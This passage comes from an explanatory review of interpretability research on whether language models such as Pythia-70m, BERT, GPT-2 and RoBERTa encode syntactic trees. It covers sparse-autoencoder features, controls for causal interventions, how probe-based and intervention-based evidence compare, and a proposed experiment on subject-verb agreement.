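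Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, took the opposite approach by first looking for features that affect a prediction and then asking what those features represent. They got the candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into many features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change Pythia-70m's preference between two continuations of an ambiguous sentence.

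They found 65 influential features for one type of ambiguity and 155 for another. Many responded to grammatical roles, such as objects or the ends of subordinate clauses, but others responded to particular words such as "the". The selected features reproduced the model's preference poorly, scoring 3.48 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Still, the method shows that syntactic features and simpler cues can both influence the same prediction, which a tree probe would not reveal.

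Interventions also need controls for overly powerful methods. *CausalGym* (2024) cites a finding that one method, which learns directly how to change a model's output, had substantial effects even on a network with random weights. The paper therefore applies Hewitt and Liang's idea to interventions. In its control task, the method must make the model produce the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" instead of the real alternatives. Selectivity is then the difference between the method's effects on the real and arbitrary words.

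Even a selective intervention may change something simpler than a tree. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) raises this concern about its own interventions on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A description based on word order fitted the vectors nearly as well as one based on task-specific structure, particularly for linguistic tasks, so the interventions might have changed only information about word positions.

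### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

The comparison of 32 models found little connection between the recovered trees and the models' behaviour, while changing BERT's vectors shifted its predictions in the direction expected from the syntax. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because BERT was not among the 32 models. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL appear in both kinds of study, and using the distance-based probe to change their vectors failed to steer their predictions.

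The interventions are stronger evidence on whether a particular model uses the information a probe reads, since they change the vectors and hold the sentence fixed. They make it likely that BERT's choice of a missing word depends on information that distance probes pick up. They have not shown that this information is a tree, and they cover only a few sentence patterns in small models. The comparison across models is the relevant evidence on whether a higher UUAS means better grammar, and it suggests that mostly it does not.

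An experiment could hide the verb in "The prints of every vase ___ Nina" and change RoBERTa's vectors until the structural probe links the gap to "vase" instead of "prints". If RoBERTa uses that link to choose the verb, its preference should shift from "aggravate" to "aggravates". Agarwal and colleagues' GloVe probe would supply the missing control, a change of the same size along directions that carry word meaning. Another change of that size in a random direction would show how much of the shift comes from simply disturbing the vectors.
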